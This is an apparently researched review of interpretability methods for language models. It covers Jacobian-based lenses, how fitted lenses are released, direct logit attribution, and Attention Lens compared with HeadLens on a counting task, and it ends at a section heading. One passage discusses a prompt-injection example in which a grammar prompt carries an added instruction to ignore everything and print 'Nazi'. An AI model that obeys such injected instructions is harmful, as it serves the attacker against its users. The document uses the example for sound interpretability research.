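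In models whose feed-forward blocks multiply two branches together, the R-lens makes two related changes. One branch usually passes through SiLU, a function equal to z times sigmoid(z), and the R-lens treats the sigmoid factor as a constant when computing derivatives. It also halves the derivative through each branch. Without the halving, each branch of a product such as 3 × 4 would receive credit for the full 12, for a total of 24. These rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method for explaining neural networks. They don't change the model's forward pass, but the resulting matrix is no longer strictly an average Jacobian.

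Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, add a change to the averaging. The J-lens gives every source position the same weight, and they found that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the J++ procedure in enough detail to follow:

1. Group each layer's activations into eight clusters of similar vectors.
2. Average the Jacobians separately within each cluster, using the LRP backward pass.
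3. Fit a positive or negative weight for each cluster, so that the combined matrix reads out the unspoken intermediate step in a set of practice questions. A prompt might ask how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, and the lens should show "heart". The fit uses only questions that the model answers correctly.
4. Add the weighted matrices together: `J⁺⁺_ℓ = w_(ℓ,1) J_(ℓ,1) + … + w_(ℓ,8) J_(ℓ,8)`.

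Ayonrinde and Lindsey note that the weights mostly serve to discard clusters with poor readouts. They also filter spurious words out of the list afterwards. In an informal research note, they report that the J++-lens shows intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or R-lens. Because the fit rewards showing intermediate steps, a fair comparison needs questions that were not used to choose the weights.

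### A sum in the code and an average in the paper

Petrowitsch and colleagues noticed that Anthropic's code computes J_ℓ slightly differently from the formula given by Gurnee and colleagues. The formula takes an expectation over both t and t′, while the code averages over the source positions t but sums over the later positions t′. The code also skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, because these attract attention largely regardless of their content (they are "attention sinks") and have unusual statistics.

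Anthropic's *global workspace* post announced the code alongside the paper. A mirrored copy of the README for the *jacobian-lens* repository confirms the sum over target positions and the average over source positions, and refers readers to the fitting module for the exact estimator. The README doesn't mention the 16 skipped positions, but the DeepSeek Coder lens offers some independent support for them, since its author followed the reference code and lists the same setting.

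Replacing an average with a sum can be harmless by itself. Suppose the code's matrix is c times the paper's, for some positive number c. Then J_ℓh_ℓ is also c times as long. LayerNorm and RMSNorm both divide by the vector's size, so c cancels and the probabilities stay the same. Normalisation code also adds a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, but this could matter only for extremely short vectors. However, a researcher who takes dot products with the rows of W_U J_ℓ without normalising would get scores c times as large, which could change which ones pass a fixed threshold.

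Whether the two matrices differ only by a factor depends on how the expectation weights pairs of positions. A prompt with n usable positions has n(n + 1)/2 pairs of a source position and the same or a later position. If all pairs have equal weight, the paper divides the total over them by n(n + 1)/2, while the code divides it by n. The code's matrix is then (n + 1)/2 times the paper's, and for prompts of equal length the readouts are identical.

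The notation can also mean that one first picks a source position at random and then picks the same or a later position to pair with it. Each source position then gets the same total weight, but the first position's weight is spread over all n positions, while the last position's weight falls only on itself. For three positions, the weights are as follows.

| Source and target position | Every pair equal | Source first, then target |
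| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 | 1/6 | 1/9 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/6 | 1/9 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/6 | 1/9 |
| 2 and 2 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 3 and 3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

No single factor converts one column into the other. Skipping the first 16 tokens of a 128-token prompt leaves 112 usable positions. Pairs with the same source and target then make up 1.8% of the weight if all pairs count equally, and 4.7% if the pairs are first averaged within each source. These same-position Jacobians include the residual stream's direct path, which is the identity matrix, so giving them more weight brings the J-lens closer to the logit lens.

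Changing the relative weights of the Jacobians can change how the words rank. Suppose a toy model's activations have two numbers, the first a score for "Poland" and the second a score for "Warsaw". The same-position Jacobian leaves the numbers unchanged, and the later-position Jacobian swaps them. With a weight of 2 on the same-position Jacobian and 1 on the later-position Jacobian, the activation (3, 1) becomes (7, 5), and "Poland" ranks first. Doubling both weights gives (14, 10), which normalises to the same vector. Weights of 1 and 2 instead give (5, 7), and "Warsaw" ranks first.

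Prompt length also changes the weighting. When the code sums over later positions, a prompt with 112 usable positions gets almost twice the weight of one with 56. Anthropic's sequences avoid this because they all have 128 tokens, but a corpus with many short documents would be affected.

The code skips the first 16 positions because they behave differently from the rest, so skipping them also changes more than the scale of the matrix. These positions make up an eighth of a 128-token prompt, but skipping them removes 23% of the pairs because they have the most positions after them.

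*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) gives another reason to expect the choice of positions to matter. It finds that the Jacobian's energy, a measure of its size, is concentrated in a small share of position pairs, and proposes using only the strongest pairs. However, Gurnee and colleagues tried a version with no future positions, a much larger change than any of these, and report that their qualitative results held. The broad findings may therefore hold under a different weighting even where the rank of a particular word changes.

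### What the public lens files contain

Most users will download a lens instead of fitting one. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page offers fitted lens files for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B. The description of the matching *jacobian lens* folder on Hugging Face names Anthropic's library but not the corpus or the number of prompts used for fitting. *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a separate demonstration that uses these files, lists the number of prompts as 1,000.

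Individuals have published other lenses. *jspace-lenses* has a lens for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct; the DeepSeek Coder collection has the same name but holds different files. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* covers 24 checkpoints of one model but includes full matrices only for the final checkpoint. The table compares some of these fits with Anthropic's original. WikiText is a collection of Wikipedia articles, and pile-10k is a small sample of the Pile, a large mixed corpus.

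| Fit | Model | Text | Prompts | Estimator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | similar to pretraining data | 1,000 | average Jacobian |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | WikiText | 300 | average Jacobian, first 16 positions skipped |
| J++-lens used by Petrowitsch and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | WikiText, plus practice questions | 64 | weighted clusters, LRP |
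| *jspace-lenses* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | "diverse prompts" | 1,000 | random projections |
| *jspace-lenses* | DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | WikiText-103 | 40 | average Jacobian, first 16 positions skipped |
| *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* | Olmo 3 7B | pile-10k | 25 | average Jacobian, first 4 positions skipped |

The number of prompts doesn't reliably indicate precision when the estimators differ. The Llama file comes from a Hutchinson estimator, which starts each backward pass from a random combination of the final state's numbers instead of from one number at a time. This gives the right matrix on average but adds noise. The file lists 32 projections, and if that means 32 per prompt, its 1,000 prompts took 32,000 backward passes. An exact fit on 25 prompts takes 102,400 passes for a model of the same width.

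The Olmo lenses also differ from the formula in that they measure the effect on the output of the second-to-last layer instead of the last. The choice seems to follow a published lens for Qwen3.5-4B that the author was trying to match.

### How closely separate fits agree

The Olmo release includes direct measurements of the agreement between fits by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Two fits of the same checkpoint on separate sets of 25 documents agreed at 0.987. If the remaining noise averages out as usual with more prompts, two 100-prompt fits would agree at about 0.997 and two 1,000-prompt fits at above 0.999. These estimates are consistent with the README for Anthropic's code, which describes about 100 prompts as usable and says that quality levels off quickly.

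Mistakes in the code are harder to spot than sampling noise. The Olmo author wrote four wrong versions, all of which gave plausible numbers. One read the residual stream at a block's input instead of its output, so it computed the neighbouring layer's matrix. The result still matched the published Qwen lens at 0.96, close enough to be mistaken for sampling noise. After the corrections, the match rose to 0.9984 across 12 concept words. Without a published file to compare against, the author would have had no obvious way to find the errors.

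High cosines can also make a lens look better than it is. Every J_ℓ contains the residual stream's direct path, so even a randomly initialised Olmo had a cosine of 0.509 with the trained one. Subtracting the direct path first reduced the cosine to 0.008. The author doesn't say whether the 0.987 was calculated before or after this subtraction.

These figures show that one person's code is consistent on two models, given similar text and settings. They compare directions instead of word lists, and they do not measure how closely a WikiText lens agrees with one fitted on the Pile, or an exact fit with one from random projections. Anyone could measure this on a model that has both kinds of lens by running them on the same activations and counting how many of the top ten words they share.

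### What to put in a release

Some of the existing releases are well documented, and between them they cover most of what a reader needs.

- **The fitted matrices for every layer.** For Llama-3.1-8B these take about 1.1 gigabytes at two bytes per number. A tuned lens also needs its constant vectors, and a J++-lens its list of filtered words, since filtering happens after the matrix has done its work.
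- **The exact model revision.** J_ℓ depends on every layer after ℓ, so further training changes it. *jspace lenses*, yet another collection with almost the same name, lists the revision beside a 100-prompt lens for Gemma 4 E4B. If researchers apply a base model's lens to its fine-tuned version, as Petrowitsch and colleagues do on purpose, they should say so.
- **The text.** This means the corpus and its version, the list of prompts, and how the code cut them. The *Jacobian lens for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct* names WikiText-103 and the fitting script in its description, but not the number of prompts. A J++-lens needs its practice questions as well.
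- **The estimator.** A reader needs to know which positions the code skips, how it weights the rest, which layer it targets, whether "layer ℓ" means the input or output of the block, and whether it uses exact derivatives, LRP or random projections. For random projections, the release should include the random seed. For a tuned lens, the equivalent is the loss and the training schedule.
- **The code and software versions, with the numerical precision.** Anthropic doesn't maintain its reference code or accept contributions to it, so fixes will probably appear in other people's copies, and a release should name the exact copy it used.
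- **Evidence that the fit worked.** *olmo-3-7b-jlens*, a placeholder for lenses still in preparation, promises the fit settings, records of convergence and a report on questions with known answers. A few saved activations with their expected word lists would let users check their own installation too.
- **The licence.** A lens is derived from the model's weights, and the Gemma files in *jspace lenses* come under Gemma's terms of use even though the code that made them is Apache 2.0.

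Releasing the scores from a published analysis also helps. Petrowitsch and colleagues provide the complete score vectors from every run, so a reader can recompute the tables without loading a model or fitting a lens.

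## How can the output of a single attention head be turned into words?

An attention layer adds one vector to the residual stream at each position, and the first job is to find a single head's share of it. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, 12 heads in each, and a residual stream of 768 numbers. Each head produces 64 numbers before the output projection. W_O splits into one slice per head because its first 64 rows only ever multiply head 1's numbers, the next 64 rows only head 2's, and so on:

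`[r_1, r_2, …, r_12] W_O = r_1 W_O^1 + r_2 W_O^2 + … + r_12 W_O^12`

where r_h is head h's output before the output projection, W_O^h is its slice of the matrix, and r_h W_O^h is its output after the projection. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues set out this split in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), an article in the online series Transformer Circuits Thread. It is exact. GPT-2 also adds a bias vector after W_O, which belongs to no head and needs its own line in any full account.

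The projection also matters when decoding a head's output into words. *VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) ran GPT2-medium on 100 factual prompts that it answered correctly, and compared the top 50 words decoded from each head with the top 50 from the whole attention block, the layer's output and the final output. Heads decoded before the projection, with their short vectors padded with zeros to full length, shared no top words with these other outputs. After the projection, the lists overlapped, and the overlap grew with depth until it dropped somewhat in the last layers.

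### Direct logit attribution

Since the residual stream is a sum, we can also split a final logit into a part for each head. Let x be the final residual stream at one position, and let u_v be the column of W_U for word v. In GPT-2 the logit of v is the dot product of u_v with

`norm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / σ(x) + β`

where σ(x) is the standard deviation of the entries, γ and β are the learned weights and bias, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Now write x as a sum of components c: the embedding, every head's output after the output projection, every feed-forward output, and the biases. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by γ can be done to each component separately. Dividing by σ(x) is the awkward step, because σ(x) depends on all the components together.

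Direct logit attribution computes σ(x) once, from the complete vector, and then uses that number for every component:

`contribution of c to v = u_v · [γ ⊙ (c − mean(c))] / σ(x)`

These contributions and the constant u_v · β sum exactly to the model's logit. Ferrando and colleagues describe the same step as treating LayerNorm as an affine map. With RMSNorm, there is no mean or β term, and σ(x) becomes the root mean square.

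Running the ordinary logit lens on a head's output gives a different result from direct logit attribution, because the lens divides each head's vector by that vector's own σ and adds β every time. If two heads' output vectors point in the same direction but one is ten times as long, the logit lens gives them essentially identical word lists and probabilities, while direct logit attribution gives the longer one ten times the contribution. Katz and Belinkov found that this difference in size matters in practice, since only the few heads with the longest output vectors in each attention block shared much vocabulary with the block as a whole.

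The method divides up a logit that the model has already produced. It doesn't predict what would happen without the head, because removing the head would change σ(x) and the inputs of every later layer. It also doesn't count what later heads do with a head's output as part of that head's contribution.

### Why the layer's top word may belong to no head

A toy example with three words shows how the per-head lists relate to the layer's output. Suppose a layer has two heads, which make these contributions to the logits:

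| | "Yamato" | "cities" | "Tokyo" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Head 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Both heads | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |

Head 1's top word is "Yamato" and head 2's is "cities", but the layer as a whole adds most to "Tokyo". Someone who read only each head's top word would conclude that the layer did not contribute to "Tokyo".

The numbers are invented, but the words come from a real case. Katz and Belinkov gave GPT-2 the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of" and examined one attention block. Of its two largest heads, one decoded to "Yamato" and other Japanese concepts, and the other to "cities". The probability of "Tokyo" in the decoded residual stream rose from below 1% before the block to 25% after it.

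A list of top words also doesn't show when a head pushes a word down. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small correctly continues with "Mary". Earlier work had identified "name mover" heads that raise the right name and "negative name mover" heads that lower it. When Katz and Belinkov decoded a negative name mover in layer 10, "Mary" ranked last in the whole vocabulary, so a reader would see it only at the bottom of the full list. The whole attention block's output decoded to "John", with "Mary" second at around 2%, but after the model added that output to the residual stream, "Mary" was at almost 93%.

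For these reasons, publishing every head's contributions to the logits of a few chosen words is safer than publishing a top-ten list for each head. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so the informative quantity is the difference between two words' logits. In the toy layer, head 1 adds 1 more to the logit for "Yamato" than to the logit for "Tokyo", and head 2 adds 1.5 more to "Tokyo" than to "Yamato", so "Tokyo" finishes 0.5 ahead.

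### Reading a head from its weights alone

All of this requires a prompt. Another approach decodes the head's matrices without running the model. Multiplying a head's value matrix by its slice of W_O gives its value-output matrix, which turns whatever the head reads at one position into what it writes at another. Placing the embedding table W_E in front and the unembedding behind gives

`M_h = W_E W_V^h W_O^h W_U`

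a table with a row and a column for every word. The entry in row s and column t measures how much the head would raise word t if it attended only to word s, and if the residual stream there still held nothing but the embedding of s. If a head maps countries to capitals, the row for "France" should have "Paris" near the top. For a vocabulary of about 50,000 words, each head's table has about 2.5 billion entries, so nobody reads all of it.

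In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) applied this to the 384 heads of GPT2-medium. Their slightly different derivation of the table calls for an inverse of the embedding matrix, but they used the transpose because the top few words represented the vector poorly with an exact pseudo-inverse. They also left out LayerNorm and the biases. They looked at the 50 highest-scoring word pairs for each head and found heads for parts of words, gender, geography, spelling and various topics. They chose the published examples by hand, so these show that some heads have readable weights but not how many do.

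In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) measured which relations a head implements, using word pairs for 20 relations such as country to capital or verb to past tense. A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs in which the second word is among the top k in the first word's row. They mostly used k = 10 for GPT-2 and k = 25 for Llama-3.1, which has a larger vocabulary. They counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads.

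To test whether the scores describe what heads do on real text, the researchers ran the models on prompts like "This is a document about England", decoded each head's actual output, and calculated the same score from it. In Llama-3.1 8B, the two scores for country to capital correlated at 0.85 across heads. Letting each head attend normally, rather than only to the word in question, made little difference for most relations, but for a word's last letter it lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.36. Some heads evidently do different things in different contexts, and a table computed from the weights can't show when they do.

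They also measured accuracy after removing heads. Setting the highest-scoring country-to-capital heads to zero cut accuracy on capital questions from 97% to 0%, while removing random heads left it at 95%. Accuracy on control tasks stayed at about 90%. The effects were less specific for other relations. Removing the heads for comparative adjectives ("fast", "faster") cut accuracy on that task from 91% to 20%, but also cut it on the control tasks from 92% to 63%. These tests are much stronger evidence than a readable list of word pairs because they tie the tables to the model's behaviour.

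Two researchers can get very different word lists from M_h even when they use identical weights. Dar and colleagues took its largest entries. Elhelo and Geva objected that this favours words with long embedding vectors, and instead started with the words whose embeddings the head stretches most. In GPT-2 xl, the two selections had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.01, so about one in a hundred of the pairs chosen by either method was chosen by both. Anyone publishing a word list for a head therefore needs to report the selection rule as well as the formula.

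Decoding a head's weights shows what the head would write for a given input word, regardless of the prompt. Decoding an activation shows what the head wrote in one particular prompt, which also depends on how it divided its attention among positions and how earlier layers changed the vectors there. For example, in a prompt about "the largest coral reef system in the world", a head in layer 9 may read a vector that already represents the Great Barrier Reef, which has no row of its own in the embedding table.

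### Attention Lens

Both approaches still use W_U, so they assume that heads write in the final layer's coordinates. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls this assumption the main limitation of decoding into the vocabulary. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), the logit lens produced words related to the model's answer for most of the heads with the highest attribution scores, but nothing readable for some influential heads.

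*Attention Lens* (Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues, 2023) replaces the unembedding matrix W_U with a separate learned matrix L for each head of GPT-2 small. Each L has 768 rows and one column for each of about 50,000 vocabulary words. Multiplying a head's output, taken after the output projection, by L gives a score for each word. Each L has about 38 million parameters, whereas a tuned lens for the same model would learn about 0.6 million per layer because it reuses W_U. The 144 attention lenses together have about 5.5 billion parameters, roughly 35 times as many as GPT-2 small.

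To train a lens, they ran the frozen model on text from BookCorpus, a collection of books, and adjusted L to bring the lens's output close to the model's own next-word prediction. The printed objective is

`L* = argmin D_KL(lens output ‖ model output)`

after softmax has turned both sets of scores into probabilities. Each lens took about 250,000 steps. They trained the twelve lenses of a layer together on 40 A100 graphics cards, at a cost of about 1,200 GPU hours per layer. For all twelve layers that comes to about 14,400 GPU hours, or 15 days if the same 40 cards handle one layer after another.

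Much of each lens matrix has no effect, because a head can write only to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional space. The head's value-output matrix is 768 by 768, but its rank is only the head dimension, here 64, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out for such matrices in general. The lens could produce the same output from the 64 numbers before the output projection, with about 3.2 million parameters instead of 38 million. Two lenses can also differ greatly as matrices and still print identical word lists, so it is better to compare a retrained lens with the original by their outputs than by their weights.

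The objective takes the two distributions in the opposite order to the tuned lens's. Suppose the model splits its probability evenly between two words, and the lens gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The loss is 0.64 under the printed objective, but would be 1.61 with the tuned lens's order. As the lens's probability for the second word approaches zero, the first figure levels off at about 0.69 and the second grows without limit. Anyone reimplementing the lens should check which order the code uses, since PyTorch's KL function takes its arguments in the opposite order to the usual notation.

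In either order, the objective shares the tuned lens's drawback of rewarding accurate prediction of the final answer, regardless of what the head contributed. In the toy layer, head 1 adds most to "Yamato". If the model usually outputs "Tokyo" when head 1 writes that vector, head 1's lens will learn to print "Tokyo", even though head 2 contributed much to that prediction. Sakarvadia and colleagues also had doubts about the objective. They argue that attention layers probably retrieve knowledge, so a lens should be trained for the relevance of a head's output to the model's input, but they left that experiment for later.

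### What layer 9, head 8 shows

The paper's main examples come from layer 9, head 8 of GPT-2 small. For the prompt "The first Black president of the United States was a member of the", the model continues with "Ku Klux Klan", and the lens's top 50 words for this head include "Negro", "Confederacy", "Railroad" and "Confederate". Sakarvadia and colleagues suggest investigating the head as a source of racial bias.

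Their other example concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a text to make a model misbehave. For the prompt "Correct the grammar in this sentence: The apple are red.", the same lens printed a line break, a bracket, "and", "a", "in" and similar common tokens. When they added an instruction to ignore everything else and print "Nazi", the list began with "German", "Holocaust", "Naz" and "Reich".

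These lists show that the head's output changes with the prompt and that the lens can turn the change into related words, but not that the head detects attacks. The second prompt adds both an injected instruction and the word "Nazi", and either could explain the change. Testing an ordinary sentence about the Nazis, or an injection asking for "banana", would separate the two. The bias example is also inconclusive, because all 144 lenses were trained to predict the same final output. Racial terms in one head's list are therefore weak evidence about that head without the other 143 lists for comparison. A more direct test, which the paper doesn't report, would be to set the head's output to zero and check whether "Ku Klux Klan" became less likely.

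A partial control does exist, in a master's thesis. Sakarvadia (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Language Models*, decoded the same head by multiplying its output by the model's own W_U, with nothing fitted. These are the first five tokens for four of the prompts:

| Prompt | Layer 9, head 8, decoded with W_U |
| --- | --- |
| "Russia is mostly located on the continent of" | "Moscow", "Russian", "Moscow", "Russia", "Kremlin" |
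| "The largest country in the world is mostly located on the continent of" | comma, line break, "the", "and", full stop |
| "George Washington fought in the" | "Washington", "Washington", "Virginia", "Virginia", "Maryland" |
| "The first black president of the United States was a member of the" | "Negro", "NAACP", "blacks", "black", "Baltimore" |

(Repeated words are separate tokens, usually with and without a leading space.)

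The last prompt differs from the paper's only in the capital letter of "Black". The plain unembedding already gives a racial word list for it, with "KKK" further down, so it isn't clear what the trained lens added on this example. The other rows suggest a simpler account, in which the head writes words associated with a subject in the prompt, and common tokens when there is no clear subject. Such a head would produce a German list for any prompt containing "Nazi", whether or not the prompt mentions an attack.

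Sakarvadia and colleagues say that their lenses give "richer interpretations" than W_U, and illustrate this with one comparison for layer 10, head 11. They don't define richness or measure it over a set of prompts. In their feature table, they mark the logit lens as unable to interpret attention heads, although their layer 10 comparison uses W_U to decode a head.

### Unfinished work and the code release

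Sakarvadia and colleagues presented Attention Lens as preliminary work at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop. They planned to evaluate it quantitatively with causal basis extraction, a method from the tuned lens paper that finds the directions a lens relies on most and checks whether the model relies on them too. They also wanted to train lenses for other models, match the training text to each model's training data, and test whether lenses still work after fine-tuning. The thesis, dated April 2024, repeats these plans and still has lenses only for GPT-2 small.

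They also hoped to train fewer lenses by sharing them between neighbouring layers. The 64-dimensional limit makes this look difficult, because if two heads wrote to unrelated 64-dimensional slices of the residual stream, a lens trained on one would cover only about a twelfth of the other's output, measured by squared length. Real heads may overlap more than that. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compared heads within one layer of a model and found only weak signs that they write to slightly less distinct subspaces than they read from. Testing whether the existing lenses can be shared would take little compute for anyone who has them.

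The code for the AttentionLens software package is public under the MIT licence. In May 2024, its documentation page gave installation steps, a training command and a pointer to demonstrations, and fuller documentation was planned. The package requires Python 3.10 or earlier and installs its other dependencies from a requirements file. Official support for Python 3.10 ends in October 2026.

The paper, the thesis chapter and the documentation page do not offer the trained lenses for download. At four bytes per number, the lenses would take about 22 gigabytes, well within what model-hosting sites accept. Without them, a reader who wants to check the list for layer 9, head 8 has to retrain at least that lens. This would take around 100 GPU hours if the training time divides evenly among the lenses, and the new lens may not produce the same words.

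## What happened when Attention Lens was rebuilt on a larger model?

Sakarvadia and colleagues trained lenses only for GPT-2 small. Another group has since built its own version for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that is more than 40 times as large and accepts images as well as text. In *Counting Circuits* (2026), Che, Xue and colleagues compared this version with their own method, HeadLens, and concluded that Attention Lens makes nearly every head look important. But the lens they tested differs from the original in its input, output, training data and training time, so only part of their conclusion applies to the original.

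### Finding the counting heads without a lens

The study is about which attention heads matter when the model counts objects in a picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 layers of 28 heads, or 784 in total. Each head's output has 128 numbers before the output projection and 3,584 after it.

Che and colleagues first ranked the heads by activation patching, the method used in the Poland transplant. They used 100 pairs of images that differed in the number of black dots, such as three and five. For each head, they replaced its output (after the output projection) with its output from the paired image, and measured how much this changed the difference between the two answers' logits. Only 43 heads, or 5.5%, scored above their threshold of 0.05. This ranking is useful for judging lenses because it doesn't depend on decoding anything into words.

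### How HeadLens works

HeadLens has one translator per layer instead of one per head. Let a_ℓ be the output of the whole attention block at layer ℓ, after the output projection and before the model adds it to the residual stream. The translator is

`T_ℓ(a) = W_ℓ a + b_ℓ`

T_ℓ starts as the identity, with b_ℓ at zero. Training adjusts W_ℓ and b_ℓ until `softmax(W_U norm(T_ℓ(a_ℓ)))` is close to the model's final output. This is a tuned lens applied to the attention block instead of the residual stream, although the printed loss has the two distributions in the same order as Attention Lens, which is the reverse of the tuned lens's order.

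To decode head h, the researcher multiplies its output r_h by the head's slice of W_O and applies the translator for that layer, with no further training:

`HeadLens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(T_ℓ(r_h W_O^h)))`

The formula in the paper's main text leaves out the normalisation, but the one in the appendix includes it, so anyone reimplementing the method has to choose between them. The choice affects how the lens treats weak heads.

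For the dot images, the paper lists the 20 heads with the highest patching scores. These are the top six:

| Head | Patching score | Attention on the image | Correct count in HeadLens's top ten | Correct count ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 26, head 26 | 0.801 | 3% | 83% | 55% |
| Layer 26, head 24 | 0.792 | 30% | 83% | 53% |
| Layer 26, head 25 | 0.716 | 31% | 92% | 77% |
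| Layer 18, head 10 | 0.521 | 94% | 13% | 3% |
| Layer 16, head 1 | 0.393 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Layer 22, head 13 | 0.289 | 54% | 68% | 48% |

HeadLens reads the count well from the three heads in layer 26, which patching also ranks highest, but gets almost nothing from the next two in that ranking. Across the full list, ten of the 20 heads put the correct count first in at most 5% of images. Che and colleagues' explanation is that middle-layer heads take information from the image and later heads assemble the answer. That is plausible, and it fits the earlier point that a head's output may be used by a later head instead of by W_U. It also means that a blank HeadLens readout doesn't show that a head is unimportant.

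The paper describes the middle-layer heads inconsistently. Its main text defines "cross-modal routing heads" partly by a high share of number words in their HeadLens lists, while its appendix says the same group does not directly encode numbers. Sorting the heads by each definition could produce different groups.

### The comparison

For the comparison, Che and colleagues used 2,000 images of coloured polygons, 200 for each count from one to ten.

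| | Rebuilt Attention Lens | HeadLens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translators trained | 784 | 28 |
| Parameters in total | about 362 million | about 360 million |
| Training steps in total | 235,200 | 14,000 |
| Running time | about 40 minutes | 38 seconds |
| Mean top-1 agreement with the model's output | 0.405 | 0.157 |
| KL divergence from the model's output | below 3 for nearly all heads | spread from 0 to 30 |
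| Best head's score divided by the mean | 2.8 | 5.8 |

Agreement means that the lens's top word matches the model's answer, whether or not the model counted correctly. Agreement is high across most of layers 14 to 27 with the rebuilt Attention Lens, while only a few heads in layer 26 stand out with HeadLens. Because patching found only 43 important heads, the paper considers HeadLens's sparser result more faithful and says that Attention Lens makes the real counting heads hard to pick out from hundreds of others. But it also reports that both methods locate heads 24 to 26 of layer 26. This is the best-supported result in the comparison, because patching found the same three heads on different images.

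Sparseness alone is weak evidence for HeadLens, because a broken lens that printed nonsense for most heads would look sparse too. The heads that stand out must also be the right ones, which the paper shows for three heads but does not measure over all 784.

The ratios of 5.8 and 2.8 are also less relevant than they appear. Che and colleagues calculate them from the "visual grounding score", which their main text defines as the share of a head's top ten words that name visual features such as colours and shapes. Number words have a separate score. The heads with the highest visual scores are mostly in layer 1, so unless the appendix mislabels the score, the ratios measure how well each method separates colour and shape heads, not counting heads.

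Some of the difference in running time between the two programs comes from how the slower one is written. HeadLens takes about one-seventeenth as many steps but finishes 63 times as fast. The paper attributes the gap partly to restarting an optimiser and reloading data for each of the 784 heads. Training a layer's heads together, as Sakarvadia and colleagues did, should avoid much of that repeated work.

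### The rebuilt lens is a different lens

| | Published Attention Lens | Rebuilt version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Input | head output after W_O, 768 numbers | head output before W_O, 128 numbers |
| Learned map leads to | scores for about 50,000 words | a vector of 3,584 numbers |
| Then | softmax | the model's own normalisation and W_U, then softmax |
| Parameters per head | about 38 million | about 0.46 million |
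| Steps per head | about 250,000 | 300 |
| Training data | books | 2,000 counting images |

(The 300 is 235,200 divided by 784.)

The parameter counts confirm that the designs differ. The rebuilt design, scaled down to GPT-2 small, would have about 50,000 parameters per head. A later version from the original group still has about 38 million per lens. Pettyjohn's *Mind Your Manners* describes that version as a refactoring onto Hugging Face's Transformers. The papers' formulas don't specify smaller details, such as the exact hook that supplies the input. Readers can check those in the public code, starting with `train_pl.py`, the training script named in the AttentionLens documentation.

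The size of the lenses was a good reason to change the design. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, each lens built to the published design would have about 545 million parameters. All 784 lenses would total about 427 billion, around 60 times the size of the model. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) also note that the per-head decoders in their group's older tool can be larger than the model they are meant to explain.

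The original group shrank the lens differently. *Table manners at scale* (Pettyjohn, 2025) introduced LoRA Lens, which starts from the frozen W_U and learns a small correction to it for each head. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so it needs far fewer parameters than a full-size correction. The group has applied LoRA Lens to models of up to 8 billion parameters, so a lens closer to the published one was feasible at Qwen's size. Pettyjohn's thesis is under embargo until 11 November 2026, after *Counting Circuits* appeared, which may explain why the comparison doesn't include LoRA Lens.

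Too little training probably doesn't explain the rebuilt lens's results. Its 300 training steps are far fewer than 250,000, or than the roughly 21,000 in Pettyjohn's refactored version, though step counts are hard to compare across maps of such different sizes. But the complaint is that the rebuilt lens imitates the model's output too well, and more training would probably make it imitate even better.

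The difference in training data is more serious. On the counting images, the target is nearly always a number from one to ten, so a lens can match the model by distinguishing ten cases, whereas on book text it has to predict from the whole vocabulary. Many heads could carry enough information for the easier task but not for the harder one, and the published lenses would then look less uniform than the rebuilt ones. Nobody appears to have measured this.

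### Which criticisms apply to the original?

The main criticism applies to both versions, because both train every head's map to imitate the model's final output, whatever the head contributed. The effect was large in the counting experiment, though that is a narrow task. Hundreds of heads gave readouts that agreed with the model, but patching found only 43 that mattered.

Che and colleagues also object that Attention Lens bypasses the output projection, W_O. The literal objection applies only to their own version, since the published lens takes its input after that projection. Their broader concern is that an unconstrained map can extract information from a head's 128 numbers that the head never passes on to the rest of the model.

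Putting W_O in front of a free map doesn't remove that worry, because a matrix placed after a head's slice of W_O can undo it exactly as long as the slice has full rank. Every linear map that the rebuilt lens could learn from the 128 numbers therefore has an equivalent that acts on the 3,584. In practice W_O may shrink some directions so much that a short training run never learns to use them, but the published lens trained for a long time. In one respect the published lens is, if anything, less constrained, because it can learn any scores for each word, while the rebuilt lens must go through the model's own W_U.

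There is some evidence that published-style lenses pick out something useful. Pettyjohn retrained all 144 lenses for GPT-2 small and counted how many of each head's top 50 words appeared in a dictionary of toxic language, averaged over 500 toxic prompts and 500 harmless ones. Subtracting a vector built from the toxic words of a high-scoring head reduced the measured toxicity of the model's text by about 29%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose by 5%. A vector built directly from the toxic dictionary made the model collapse. Selecting words with the lens evidently helped, but Pettyjohn didn't test words decoded from the same head by plain W_U, so we don't know whether the trained lens was needed.

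### Does a weak head give a weak signal in HeadLens?

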